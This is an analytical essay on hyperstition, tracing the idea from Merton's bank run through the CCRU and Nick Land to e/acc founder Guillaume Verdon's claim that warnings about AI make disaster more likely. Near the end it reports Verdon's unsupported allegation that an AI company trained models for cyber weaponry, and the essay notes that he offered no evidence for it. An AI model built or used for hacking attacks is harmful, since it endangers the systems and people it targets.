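# Hyperstition: the theory of fictions that make themselves real, and its use by effective accelerationism

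## What is a hyperstition?

A hyperstition is an idea, often an openly fictional one, that helps make itself true as people spread it and act on it. The concept comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group that formed around the theorist Sadie Plant and the philosopher Nick Land at the University of Warwick, in England, in 1995. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants faster progress in artificial intelligence, now uses it as an argument for optimism. The mechanism is older than the word and is usually explained with the example of a bank run.

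### Merton's bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) used an imaginary bank to show how a false belief can become true. In 1932, the Last National Bank is in good health. One Wednesday, two dozen factory workers queue to withdraw their money because they have heard, wrongly, that the bank is insolvent. A bank lends out much of what it takes in, so it can pay some of its depositors on any given day but never all of them at once. Each withdrawal leaves less for the other depositors, which gives them more reason to join the queue. By Thursday night, the withdrawals have caused the bank to fail, making the rumour true.

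Merton named this pattern the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which "a false definition of the situation" leads to behaviour that makes the false idea true. He took the idea from another American sociologist, W. I. Thomas, who wrote, "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." The pattern occurs only in human affairs. A prediction that Halley's comet will return has no effect on the comet, but a prediction about a bank reaches the people the bank depends on. Merton's other examples are a student who fails an exam because he worries instead of studying, and two nations that arm against each other because both think war is inevitable.

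Merton's serious example was the exclusion of Black workers from trade unions. White unionists kept them out on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Black workers, excluded by the unions and turned away by most employers, then took the jobs that strikes left open, and the unionists took this as proof that they had been right. Merton called the result a "reign of error", because the prophet can always cite the outcome as evidence. But he tested the unionists' belief against industries whose unions had since admitted Black members, and found that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared there.

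Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, built this kind of test into the definition. Suppose a teacher believes a pupil is gifted and therefore teaches her better, and the pupil does well. The belief is self-fulfilling only if she would have done poorly under a teacher who thought her mediocre. If she would have done well regardless, the teacher had judged her correctly. Biggs also requires, as Merton had only implied, that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think the belief was true from the start. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but none of them misunderstands the reason, so Biggs does not count the rule of the road as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

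In a footnote, Merton mentioned the reverse case, a prediction that changes people's behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true. He called this a "suicidal prophecy", though it is now more often called a self-defeating prophecy. If the radio announces that a bridge will be jammed at five o'clock, enough drivers may take another route to leave it clear. Biggs remarks that scholars have paid little attention to this effect. It matters a good deal for warnings, since people who give them generally hope to be wrong. The same prediction can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. Depositors who hear that a bank is about to fail will rush to withdraw their money, whereas a central bank that hears it early enough may lend the bank money and save it. The outcome depends on who hears the prediction, what they can do about it, and how strongly they react.

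### From superstition to hyperstition

Land gave his plainest account of the word in *Hyperstition*, an interview with Delphi Carstens (2009). He said that superstitions are merely false beliefs, while hyperstitions "function causally to bring about their own reality". Someone who thinks that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck is wrong, however many people agree. A hyperstition may start out just as false, but people's belief in it helps make it true. Land described the process as a positive feedback circuit with culture as one of its components. As an idea spreads, people put more money and effort into it, which makes it look more real and helps it spread further.

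His two main examples were cyberspace and Jerusalem. He said that the fictional idea of cyberspace helped to attract the investment that soon made it real. He also said that the Abrahamic religions have treated Jerusalem as a holy city with a special place in world history, and that the resulting cultural and political investment gave it that place. He added that capitalist economies are especially sensitive to hyperstition, because confidence strengthens them and its loss weakens them.

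This is recognisably Merton's loop, and Land also defined hyperstition as "the experimental (techno-)science of self-fulfilling prophecies". But Merton's depositors believe the rumour, whereas people who read William Gibson's novels in the 1980s knew that cyberspace was fiction. If Land is right, the idea still helped bring cyberspace about, as a picture of something that could exist and might be profitable. Khôra Hawthorne Martel's *The Hegemony of Hyperstition* (2021) finds a joke about this in the word itself, since a hyperstition would be a superstition that comes with the knowledge that it is not strictly true.

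Land's examples also spread through novels, scriptures and markets over years or centuries, whereas Merton's bank run takes two days among the customers of one bank. Because nobody has to be deceived, people can spread a hyperstition on purpose, hoping to bring about its effects. Biggs's condition that the participants misunderstand their own part therefore no longer applies, or at least not to all of them. Biggs discusses an intermediate case, in which people who believe Marxism's prediction of a revolution may start one, half aware that they are making the prediction come true. He thinks that even they must be convinced that the theory expresses some underlying truth about society. Hyperstitions probably also require some belief. The novelist can know that the story is invented, but an investor who later acts on it has to believe at least that the thing is possible and that other investors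 will think so too.

Merton would have had doubts about doing this deliberately. He thought a vicious circle breaks only when people abandon the belief that started it. He had little faith in campaigns to make them do so, writing that good will "cannot be turned on and off like a faucet".

In 1999 the CCRU's website described the group as a "rumour mill" much occupied with spreading hype about Y2K. This was the fault that threatened to confuse computers at the turn of the millennium, because programmers had stored years as two digits and a machine could not tell 2000 from 1900. The group argued that hype is already part of the event it anticipates, because it makes people act. Even if no computer failed on New Year's Day, it said, the bug would have been a disaster for capitalism because of the money already spent on it. The bug was indeed expensive, but the alarm also led people to make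 repairs, and most computers kept working when the day came. People still dispute how much of that was due to the repairs. If much of it was, the Y2K warnings were self-fulfilling about the expense but self-defeating about the collapse, which they helped prevent.

The problem with the concept is that it is too broad. People have always imagined things and then built them, and if a novel about computer networks counts as a hyperstition, it is hard to see why an architect's drawing does not. It helps to ask, as Biggs does, whether things would have gone differently without the idea. For Jerusalem the answer is plausibly yes, since little about the site explains the attention it has had. For cyberspace it is much less clear. The American military had connected computers through ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, years before Gibson's novels, and networks might have attracted heavy investment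 under some duller name. Land gave Carstens no evidence on this point. He also granted that a hyperstition turns lies into truths only under "favorable" circumstances, "whose exact nature requires further investigation".

### Where the word comes from

The usual date for Land's coining of the word, 1995, is probably wrong. It relies on a later essay, Carstens's *Hyperstition* (2010), which gives a four-part definition and credits it to Land in "the Catacomic (1995:1)". The last part of the definition is a call to the "Old Ones", the monstrous gods of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. 0rphan Drift, an art collective that worked with the CCRU, dates what it calls the Katacomic to 1999 in *Meshed Katacomic*, a page about the publication. The Katacomic was a warped sort of graphic novel with text by the CCRU, in an edition of 100 copies. It accompanied a joint project at a London gallery, which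 ran from 26 February to 28 March 1999, according to 0rphan Drift's *Syzygy*.

The odd title makes it likely that Carstens meant this work. If so, 1995 is the year the CCRU began, not the year of the text. Carstens also dates Land's essay *Meltdown* to 1995, but according to the reprint in CCRU's *Abstract Culture* (2024), the group's journal published it in winter 1997. Earlier versions of either text may have circulated in typescript, so these dates don't settle when Land first used the word. The evidence is firmer from spring 1999, when the CCRU published a special issue of the journal titled *Digital Hyperstition*. The group's *Glossary*, a list of its invented vocabulary, dates from the same year and includes the definition.

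It is also uncertain whether one person coined the term. Carstens credits the word to the group and the definition to Land, and the CCRU published many of its texts under its collective name. The group chose to keep poor records of itself. It said it opposed "stable temporality", and it quoted with evident relish an official statement that "Ccru does not, has not and will never exist." Because their standing at Warwick was in dispute, the members were using an office in Leamington Spa, a few miles from the university, when the music journalist Simon Reynolds (2009) wrote *Renegade Academia* in 1999, ten years before he posted it.

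Writers disagree about how the word was formed. Carstens reads it as "hyper" plus "superstition". *Who's Afraid of (Left) Hyperstitions?*, by the theorists Avanessian and Hennig, reads it as "hype" plus "superstition", which suits a theory about the fast circulation of ideas. Martel reports a third derivation, in which somebody joined "hyper" directly to "stition" with only a passing pun on superstition, and concludes that there is really no evidence for that or for Carstens's version. The choice matters little, since all of these writers use the word for fictions that become real.

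### Accelerationism, e/acc and AI risk narratives

Land left Warwick in 1998, suffered a breakdown in the early 2000s, and later resurfaced in Shanghai as a writer of the reactionary right. He is best known for accelerationism, the view that the way beyond the present order is to let capitalism and technology run faster. *Meltdown* quotes accelerationism's motto, a passage in which the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari ask whether the revolutionary path might be to go further into the market, to "accelerate the process". Land now has wealthy readers. According to The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, the technology investor Marc Andreessen lists him as a "patron saint" of his thinking.

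Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a related but more optimistic movement. It began online in 2022, and its supporters want the world to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. The name is a dig at effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members who worry about AI. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, is a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and then started the computer hardware company Extropic. He posts as Beff Jezos, a play on Jeff Bezos, and his real name became public only in December 2023.

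E/acc most dislikes the AI risk narrative, meaning any public account, forecast or fiction in which advanced AI does great harm. The term covers a researcher's estimate of the odds of catastrophe, Elon Musk's remark that developing AI is "summoning the demon", which The Spectator raised with Land, and *The Terminator*. According to the online magazine 421, Land took the film, in which a killer machine comes back from the future to prevent its own defeat, as a model of how a hyperstition works.

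People now use the word in three ways. Among readers of Land and the CCRU, it is still a theory of culture about how fictions shape history. Supporters of e/acc treat it as a reason for optimism, arguing that if ideas about the future help to produce it, people should spread the good ones. It is also an accusation against people who warn about AI, that they make a disaster more likely by repeatedly describing it. That charge holds only if the warnings are self-fulfilling, and a warning can also lead people to prevent the disaster.

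## How did the CCRU think a fiction could make itself real?

The CCRU defined a hyperstition as an element of culture that makes itself real, a fictional quantity that works as a time-travelling device, a coincidence intensifier, and a call to the Old Ones. Only the first part of this definition resembles Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, and the group did little to explain the rest. Much of its writing on the subject was fiction, full of invented scholars and cults, so readers have to judge how much of the theory its members meant seriously.

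### The four-part definition

The group's full wording for the opening phrase is "element of effective culture that makes itself real". "Effective" probably means that the element has effects. "Makes itself real" is shorthand, since an idea has no effect until somebody acts on it. Carstens compares hyperstitions with the biologist Richard Dawkins's memes, ideas that spread from person to person by copying, rather as genes do. A meme only has to spread, as the idea of unicorns has even though unicorns don't exist, but a hyperstition also has to change the world until the world resembles it.

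A fiction can become real by degrees. Martel gives the example of the phone app, which was once unthinkable, then imaginable as science fiction, and by 2021 so ordinary that most things had one. The example doesn't show that imagining apps helped bring them about.

The phrase about time travel exists in two versions. In *Accelerationism, Hyperstition and Myth-Science*, the art theorist Simon O'Sullivan copied it from the CCRU's website as "fictional quantity functional as a time-traveling device", while Carstens has "quality" instead of "quantity". "Quantity" is more likely to be right, because the group was obsessed with numbers and the word suits something that can be more or less real. O'Sullivan takes the phrase to mean that a vision of the future comes back to engineer its own history. On the plainest reading, the time travel happens only inside the story. A novelist describes the year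 2050, people read the description now, and some of them spend the next decades building what they read about. Something similar happens in stock markets. A young company without profits sells shares to people who expect profits, and spends the money on the business that may one day earn them.

"Coincidence intensifier" is harder to defend. Land told Carstens that coincidences betray "an alien order of time", and the CCRU looked for them in numbers. De Rosario's *Apocalypse* (1998), a mock magazine article on the group's website, has an invented mathematician who adds up the digits of a number until only one digit remains, so that 16 becomes 7 and 92 becomes 2. She finds it odd that nines never affect the result, but this follows from counting in tens, where adding up the digits gives the remainder after division by nine (with nine standing in for zero). There are also only nine possible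 answers, so two numbers picked at random have about one chance in nine of matching. Ten numbers make 45 pairs, and about five of those will match by luck, so anyone who looks for coincidences this way will keep finding them.

The phrase has a sensible reading. People who have taken up an idea notice whatever fits it, which makes the idea feel truer without changing anything else. But people who share an idea also start to act alike. If enough engineers have read the same novel, several companies may build similar devices without consulting each other. The resemblance will be real, and the novel will be its common cause. O'Sullivan treats coincidence as a side effect of the process by which a fiction becomes real, which seems about right.

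The last part of the definition is the call to the Old Ones, Lovecraft's monstrous gods. Carstens says they can be taken literally or as an image of whatever people cannot contain, including the end that awaits every culture. In the interview, Land loosely quoted the horror film *In the Mouth of Madness*, in which a novelist discovers that the monsters he thought he had invented have been telling him what to write. To humans, Land said, beliefs seem to turn into realities, but to the Old Ones, human minds are only incubators. Without the supernatural element, the claim is that nobody who spreads an idea controls what it becomes, and that large numbers of people can together bring about something none of them chose. O'Sullivan reads *Meltdown* this way, with capitalism as the monster and humans as its puppets. This part of the definition fits least well with e/acc's optimism, because people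 who call the Old Ones can't control what happens once the Old Ones arrive.

### Burroughs in the library

The CCRU explained itself at greatest length in a story, *Lemurian Time War*. It purports to record what an informant, whom the group calls William Kaye, told them at their only meeting, in March 1999. Kaye worked in the private library of an occultist named Peter Vysparov. According to Kaye, the American novelist William Burroughs visited the library in New York in December 1958 and came across an old picture book, *The Ghost Lemurs of Madagascar*. Burroughs fell into a trance and remembered writing the book as an old man, decades in the future.

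Burroughs really did write a story with that title, and the magazine *Omni* published it in 1987. According to Kaye, the library's copy was much older. A pirate called Captain Mission had written it out by hand some three centuries before, and the library had catalogued it since 1789, although the text gives the date as 1987. A secret organisation, the Board, wants Burroughs to write the story on schedule, so that past and future agree and the disturbance ends. Burroughs writes it, but later changes the ending.

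Kaye explains the Board's anxiety by contrasting loops with spirals. A closed loop only repeats itself, while a spiral comes round to a slightly different place each time, so it always has a loose end from which it can spread. This is the nearest thing in the story to a technical idea, and it matches Land's later account of feedback, in which each pass round the circuit makes the idea a little stronger.

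The group mixed real things with invented ones and then cast doubt on its own story. Burroughs did take up cut-ups, the technique of slicing pages apart and rearranging the pieces, at about the time the story claims. Kaye and Vysparov are invented, and Mission probably is too, since historians know of him only from a book about pirates, published in the 1720s, that is full of tall tales. The CCRU says it finds much of Kaye's tale extremely implausible and found no evidence that Burroughs travelled to the United States at the time.

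Kaye sets out the theory in his remarks on Burroughs. He holds that reality consists of fictions, by which he means systems of signs that shape what people perceive, feel and do. For example, nothing in the sky marks the beginning of the year 2000, but the date determines when people celebrate and when their contracts run out. The Cybergoths, a cult that the CCRU made up, reject the official calendar. They continue from the two-digit 99 that computers used for 1999, so their next year is 100. Both calendars are conventions, but far more people and machines act on the official one.

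Kaye accuses postmodernists of not caring what is real, whereas he cares how far a fiction has got towards being real. He doesn't mention the limits of the claim that fictions can make themselves real. Money, borders and calendars exist because people act as though they do, but rivers and viruses would exist even if nobody acted that way. Kaye makes much of a line in which Burroughs wonders whether a virus might be a series of pictures that makes itself real, but a virus copies itself even in people who have never heard of it.

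He also explains why anyone would put such ideas in a novel. The ruling order, which Burroughs called the One God Universe, is a fiction too, but its supporters insist that it is plain truth. They tolerate novels because they think novels are harmless, so a writer can use one to introduce ideas that would otherwise meet resistance. This implies that people examine stories less critically than forecasts, which may be true, but the CCRU offered no evidence for it.

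### Acting without believing

The theory's best-known line is that hype "actually makes things happen". Carstens attributes it to the CCRU's website, and Avanessian and Hennig attribute it to the CCRU itself. In the original, the speaker is Dr Linda Trent, an academic at Miskatonic University, which Lovecraft invented. Trent says that a hyperstition is more like hype than like religious faith. Something that isn't real now may become real, and "once it's real, in a sense, it's always been."

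Kaye calls the proper attitude "positive unbelief". It means treating every picture of the world as provisional and asking what can be done with it, without first settling whether it is true. He says the ruling order cannot do this because it depends on sincere belief. A CCRU satire applies the idea to finance. In it, a guru named Jack Schwarz teaches trading with chants and gongs, and the lesson is that it no longer matters what people believe, only what they can treat as real.

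People can help make a fiction real without believing it. A trader who thinks a company is worthless may still buy its shares if she expects other traders to pay more for them next week. If the others reason the same way, the price rises although nobody believes in the company, and the company can use the high price to raise money and perhaps build something after all. Likewise, a depositor who knows that Merton's bank is sound still has a reason to join the queue once it is long enough, because the withdrawals will ruin the bank even if the rumour is false.

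So hype can work even if traders don't believe the story, as long as they keep expecting someone else to buy. This also makes a hyperstition harder to stop than an ordinary false rumour. Showing that a rumour is false may calm at least the depositors who believed it, but pointing out that a hyperstition is made up achieves very little, because everyone already knew that.

### Land's circuit and the case of cyberspace

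When Land called hyperstition a positive feedback circuit, he was borrowing from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating down when the room gets warm. A microphone held next to its own loudspeaker produces positive feedback, in which a small noise comes back louder and louder until it becomes a howl. Land had long preferred positive feedback. O'Sullivan notes that Land's essay *Circuitries* contrasts it with the stabilising kind and calls for more and more deviation from the norm.

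In the interview, Land named the property that makes the circuit possible, "the sensitivity of the object to its postulation". An object is sensitive in this sense if it changes when people suppose something about it, as share prices do but comets don't. Land distinguished this from the view that reality is just talk, saying that the object is really there but responds to how people approach it. The idea is quite modest and excludes most of nature. Land didn't discuss how sensitive anything is.

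Land also left out Merton's self-defeating prophecy, in which a forecast pushes events away from what it predicts. That is negative feedback, and Land's definition of hyperstition admits only positive feedback. When Carstens asked him whether writing about the apocalypse drives it back into the shadows or helps to bring it about, Land replied that for people who think as he does, it helps to bring it about. He gave no argument, but the answer follows from his definition, which implies that every warning helps to cause what it warns against.

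Jerusalem, one of Land's two examples, suits the theory well because a city's importance consists largely in how people treat it. Even here the fiction comes true only in part, because no amount of attention could make it true that God chose the city, which is what believers claimed.

His other example was cyberspace, which fits the theory less neatly because existing technology had already influenced the fiction. William Gibson introduced the word in a 1982 short story in *Omni* and made it famous with his 1984 novel *Neuromancer*. Gibson's cyberspace is a shared hallucination. Users enter it by wiring their nervous systems to a computer, and they see the world's data as shapes of light in a dark space. Gibson wrote the novel on a manual typewriter and knew little about computers, but he has said that he got part of the idea from watching how absorbed people were in arcade games.

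William Gibson's fiction did influence some work on virtual reality. In the late 1980s Autodesk, a drafting-software company, started a virtual-reality project, named it Cyberspace and tried to register the word as a trademark. The company was spending money on something it had named after a novelist's invention, as Land said happened. But engineers had been working on virtual reality for a long time. Ivan Sutherland built a head-mounted display in 1968, and NASA was developing headsets in the mid-1980s.

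In the 1990s, investors put most of the money into the World Wide Web, which was developed at a physics laboratory for sharing documents and consisted of pages of text and pictures on a flat screen. Virtual-reality headsets looked much more like Gibson's cyberspace, but they sold badly during the same boom. Journalists and politicians began calling the web "cyberspace", so it is easy to mistake the spread of Gibson's word for the success of the technology he described.

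Virtual reality later had a second chance, again influenced by a novel. Facebook bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014 for about two billion dollars. In 2021 it renamed itself Meta, after the metaverse, a virtual world in Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992). It has put tens of billions of dollars into the project, but most people still go online by looking at a flat screen. Fiction plainly influenced the investment, but the investment did not "rapidly" turn the fiction into reality the way Land said it had with cyberspace.

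We cannot tell from history whether the internet would have developed without Gibson's novels, but France's Minitel network is a helpful comparison. France began giving telephone subscribers free Minitel terminals in the early 1980s, before *Neuromancer* appeared, and within a few years millions of households were using them to look up numbers, book trains and send messages. The French state paid for the network and had no glamorous fiction to promote it. Gibson's novels probably influenced what some engineers tried to build, and certainly influenced what people called the result, but there is little reason to think they did much more.

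### Does the future act on the past?

Land and the CCRU often wrote as though hyperstitions came from the future. Taken literally, this means that later events cause earlier ones. On a deflationary reading, people's present ideas about the future cause them to act in the present. O'Sullivan quotes the question that closes *Circuitries*, where Land asks how it would feel to be smuggled back out of the future to subvert the conditions that led to it. The question fits either reading.

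The critic Benjamin Noys, who did much to popularise the term "accelerationism", has pointed to *The Terminator* and its time-travel paradoxes as an influence on the concept. In the 1991 sequel, for example, engineers study a chip from a wrecked killing machine that came from a future war between humanity and an artificial intelligence. They use the chip to develop that same artificial intelligence. The machine's design came from their work, so nobody ever invented it.

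Physicists take one version of such a loop seriously. Some solutions to Einstein's equations contain closed timelike curves, paths through space and time that return to their starting point, so that an event could be among its own causes. Nobody has ever observed one. In a note to *Lemurian Time War*, the CCRU argues that these loops can only bring about what must happen, so if no other kind of time travel were possible, the Board would have nothing to police.

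Unlike the chip's design, the film's story has an inventor. James Cameron thought of it in the early 1980s, using older science fiction. Although the story is set in the future, if an engineer now builds something because of it, the influence runs forwards in time, from Cameron to the audience to the engineer.

Failed predictions are the best evidence against the literal claim that the future acts on the past. In 1999 investors put fortunes into internet companies that closed within two years. The futures they expected never existed, so those futures cannot have caused the investment. Yet investors funded these companies just as quickly as the ones that survived, because they expected them to succeed. If expectation is enough to explain investment in the failures, it is also enough to explain investment in the successes, without any influence from the future.

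This is enough to explain all of the CCRU's real examples. Believers owned the books that contained the prophecies about Jerusalem, and people could buy Gibson's novels in shops. An effect would come before its cause only if something appeared that nothing in the past or present could have produced. The group had to make up its example of this, a story from 1987 that appears in a catalogue from 1789.

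Defenders of Land might say that he meant convergence. Carstens quotes a passage of *Meltdown* about "convergent waves" that register the future's influence on its past, and a remark that what feels like catastrophe is really "the future coming together". If many separate developments are heading for the same end, naming that end may be the quickest way to explain them. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl finishes at the bottom, so we can predict where it will stop without tracing its route. But it stops there because of the shape the bowl already had when the marble started to roll, not because the bottom pulls it from the future.

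Land's later essays, which O'Sullivan summarises, describe capitalism as a self-reinforcing process that is turning into an inhuman intelligence. Read as a claim about convergence, this predicts where present incentives lead, and it may be wrong. Land would probably reject this reading as too tame, since he told Carstens that something outside historical time works through the process. Whether a fiction comes true is not evidence for or against that claim.

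Later events can alter earlier ones in one sense, by changing which descriptions of them are true. Nobody in 1618 could have said that the Thirty Years War had begun, because it took thirty years for that to become the right description. Avanessian and Hennig rely on changes of this sort. Their example is a 2014 summer school in Berlin and a 2016 film about hyperstition. In the film, a man speaking from 2026 explains that people know the school mainly through the film, which has become what the school was. Trent's line about having always been real is true in this way, but the new description does not change what anybody did in 1618 or in Berlin.

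### Arguments over its politics and its use

Avanessian and Hennig want to keep the mechanism but change its politics. They distinguish reactionary hyperstitions, which spread fear and panic, from emancipatory ones, which build confidence and cohesion. They also criticise Land for the idea that hyperstition speeds up chaos and dissolution, though the sentence they quote against him is Carstens's summary, not Land's own words. One of their examples for the left is McKenzie Wark's Carbon Liberation Front, a mock political movement that wants to free carbon imprisoned underground. Readers are meant to imagine that the Front has won, then look back from that future at what they should be doing now.

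Fear and confidence do not separate progressive hyperstitions from Land's very well. The Carbon Liberation Front works, if it works, by alarming people, while Land says capitalism feeds on confidence. Avanessian and Hennig have a better criterion: a progressive hyperstition steers, whereas Land's only goes faster, and it changes who gets to speak. That may be a good political aim, but it distinguishes hyperstitions only by their politics, and people with any politics can use the same mechanism. *Hyperstitional Communication and the Reactosphere* (Zoda, 2021) uses the CCRU's concept to explain how far-right memes circulate within neoreaction, the anti-democratic movement that Land joined.

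Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim, in *Prometheus and Gaia* (2022), make a deeper objection to the left-wing version. They say its supporters refuse to know in advance what a humane civilisation would look like, and treat progress as entirely open and a matter of free choice. Progress then consists of fictions meant to come true. But people who cannot say what a humane society is have no grounds for preferring one fiction to another. Avanessian and Hennig could answer that people can correct their course, but a correction also needs some idea of what would be better. Fluss and Frim are less fair about the mechanism. They describe it as letting even fanciful beliefs shape the present retroactively, but Land claimed this only for favourable circumstances.

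O'Sullivan also worries about the politics, especially the theories of racial biology on the blogs that Land links to. He distinguishes between myths that depend on excluding people and myths that are open to anyone. But he thinks left-wing accelerationists were wrong to adopt the feedback loop but drop the monsters, because Land's myth grips even readers who reject everything he stands for, and arguments alone will not compete with it.

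In *From Science Fiction to Science Fictioning*, O'Sullivan proposes treating hyperstition as a way of making art. His example is *Cyberpositive*, a 1996 book by 0rphan Drift. The group wrote it as if from the year 2012, in the broken syntax of the machines they were predicting, and some of its more than 400 pages contain only zeros and ones. O'Sullivan thinks such a book gives the reader a piece of another time, where an ordinary novel would describe it. By this standard, nothing that happened in 2012 could show that *Cyberpositive* had failed. That is fine for a work of art, but it means his version of hyperstition no longer explains how fictions come true.

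Other scholars use the word mainly to interpret texts. *AI singularity fantasies* (2025), a thesis from the University of British Columbia, compares Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) with a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and concludes that together they demonstrate hyperstition by making a myth of machine intelligence as an all-powerful force. Comparing the texts can show that two books written more than a century apart share a myth, but not whether the myth led anyone to build anything.

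In *The lore of hyperstition* (2025), Jamie Brassett and John O'Reilly start from the concept's current association with conspiracy theories, apocalyptic cults and ethnonationalism. They think hyperstition gets its power by circulating as lore (the stories, rituals and objects that a group hands on), and they want to turn that lore towards design fiction. Designers who work this way make props from an imagined future, such as the packaging or instruction manual of a product that doesn't exist, so that people can react to it as if it did. A 2025 newsletter from Near Future Laboratory, a design group, recommends the method to organisations as a practical way of using hyperstition. This claim is close to saying that people build things more readily when someone has shown them a model, and has little to do with the Old Ones. A company could test it by comparing projects that began with and without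 such a prop.

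## What have the founders of e/acc claimed for hyperstition?

The founders of e/acc kept the CCRU's idea that beliefs about the future help to produce it, but dropped the Old Ones. Guillaume Verdon now claims that people steer the world towards whatever they expect, so that dwelling on AI disaster makes it more likely and expecting a good future helps to bring it about. He gave his fullest account in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu at a forecasting conference in Berkeley in the summer of 2026. The movement began earlier, in 2022, with an argument from physics in which belief hardly mattered.

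### From faith to hyperstition

Verdon launched e/acc on Twitter in May 2022, calling it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. That July he and a co-founder who posts as bayeslord published the movement's principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). Starting from thermodynamics, they wrote that the universe favours arrangements of matter that are better at capturing energy and giving it off as heat, as living things do. They treated evolution, intelligence and markets as improvements in this process. They also called capitalism a form of intelligence, because competition sends resources to whichever companies are useful to civilisation, and credited Land with the idea in a footnote.

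The word "hyperstition" does not appear in the *Notes*. The founders came closest to the idea when they asked for "faith in the dynamical adaptation process", meaning that people should trust the process and let it run. They did not claim that this faith would make the process succeed. They criticized "fear-mongering" about new technology only as a worse response than letting the market find uses for it.

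By early 2023 Verdon was saying something quite different, in a public audio discussion on Twitter with bayeslord and Marc Andreessen. A rough transcript survives as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Verdon said that clever friends of his had become depressed about the future after reading too much about AI risk, and that he had heard of suicides, so he had wanted to spread "a viral ideology of positivity". He called e/acc "a memetic warfare weapon" and said he had reverse-engineered it, starting from the behaviour he wanted, people building better technology faster, and working back to a culture that would produce it. This is the idea of hyperstition, though he did not call it that.

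Andreessen added a theory of why the culture needed help. He said the brain has a fear circuit that fires constantly and a curiosity circuit that encourages exploration, but no optimism circuit. He offered no evidence for this, and it doesn't fit well with what psychologists have found about people's expectations for their own lives. Students in a well-known 1980 study by Neil Weinstein thought good things were more likely to happen to them than to their classmates, and bad things less likely.

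Andreessen published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* summarises him as arguing that regulation had held back and demoralised human ingenuity, and that the only way forward was to develop technology, especially AI, faster. He named Verdon and Land each a "patron saint" of techno-optimism. In this summary, morale matters because demoralised people build less, which is a weaker claim than that predictions make themselves true.

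Verdon did use Land's word that December, a few weeks after Forbes revealed his identity, on the computer scientist Lex Fridman's podcast. In *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Fridman introduced him by quoting his description of e/acc as "a memetic optimism virus". Verdon said that pessimism about technology had been spreading in late 2021 and early 2022 because social-media algorithms amplified it. He called this "doom mindset" destructive because it is "hyperstitious", meaning that believing in doom makes it more likely. He said that optimism works the same way, and that he had felt some responsibility to engineer a movement around it. This may well have been his motive from the start, but he explained it this way only afterwards.

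Fridman remarked that a lot of ideas probably have this property. Verdon didn't pursue the point, but the CCRU's definition has the same problem. If nearly every belief about the future affects it somewhat, the important question is how much.

The investor Joe Lonsdale, who also interviewed Verdon, described the idea in his notes to the episode without using the word "hyperstition". He wrote that societies tend to work towards the stories they tell themselves, and that inspiring science fiction "fifty years ago" came before the space and digital ages. But fifty years before any interview about e/acc was the 1970s, when astronauts had already walked on the Moon. Older science fiction did inspire some rocket engineers, and would have been a better example.

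### Optimism as a cause

In 2026 Verdon was using "hyperstition" as a verb, for something people do to an outcome by thinking about it. His most modest claim is that optimism improves a person's own prospects, and he gives his company, Extropic, as an example. Ordinary chips use energy to suppress the random jitter of electrons, and Extropic is trying to build chips that use the jitter to calculate. Verdon left an established career in quantum computing to start the company. He told Hsu that he had to be a slightly insane optimist to try, and that without that optimism the technology might not have existed for another twenty years or so. He also said that he had talked about having more agency and then acquired it.

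Optimism almost certainly played some part in this, since few people start a company they expect to fail, but the founders of failed chip companies were presumably optimists too. Land said that hyperstition depends on how sensitive an object is to what people believe about it. Verdon's confidence affects investors and engineers, but not the physics of the chips. In the interview he spoke of getting 10,000 times more intelligence per watt and said an announcement would come soon. If the chips can't do that, his optimism will have produced a company but not the technology.

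Verdon claims more broadly that collective belief directs talent and money, and through them technology, which is why he spends time on philosophy when he could be building chips. His example is Elon Musk. In Verdon's telling, Musk concentrated on technology until about 2022, realised that a decaying culture would block his plans, and then set out to shape the culture through Twitter, now X. Verdon also said that he regularly hears from former pessimists who were depressed about AI and have since been "saved" by e/acc, and gave the example of someone who started a company instead of joining an AI safety laboratory.

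This is the most plausible part of Verdon's theory, and the most ordinary. Investors finance what they expect to succeed, and students choose careers they expect to matter. But his evidence is weak. Musk had already built up Tesla and SpaceX before he decided that culture came first, so his career doesn't show that a favourable culture has to come before the technology. The messages of thanks Verdon receives don't show how many people read e/acc and carried on as before.

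### How fear might do harm

Verdon advises people who worry about AI to stop thinking about it, which he says would make a disaster much less likely. He compared this with research on dangerous viruses, in which scientists preoccupied with terrible outbreaks start exploring the viruses that could cause them, and then one escapes from the laboratory. In his words, the scientists "hyperstitioned the outcome" they didn't want.

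Such accidents do happen. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had probably come from a research laboratory in the same building. But worry about smallpox had also led governments to vaccinate people around the world, which by then had nearly eradicated the disease. Nor do these accidents depend on anyone's prediction, since a scientist who thinks an outbreak is very unlikely can let a virus escape as easily as one who expects it. Verdon is describing a side effect of preparing for a danger, and that side effect has to be weighed against whatever the preparation prevents.

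He applied the same reasoning to hacking. He said that one AI company had trained a model specifically on cyber weaponry, and he mentioned Fable and Mythos, two Anthropic models. The company then got into a public dispute with the American government over them, which he thought it could have avoided by only trying to build a very intelligent model. He gave no evidence that Anthropic had trained its models to attack. A company could also end up with such a model without being obsessed with hacking, because a model that is generally better at writing and checking code will be better at finding weaknesses in it.

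Verdon compared people's attention to a driver's, saying that the car goes where the driver looks. Motorcycle instructors teach something similar because riders who stare at a pothole tend to hit it, but the instructors also warn riders about potholes.

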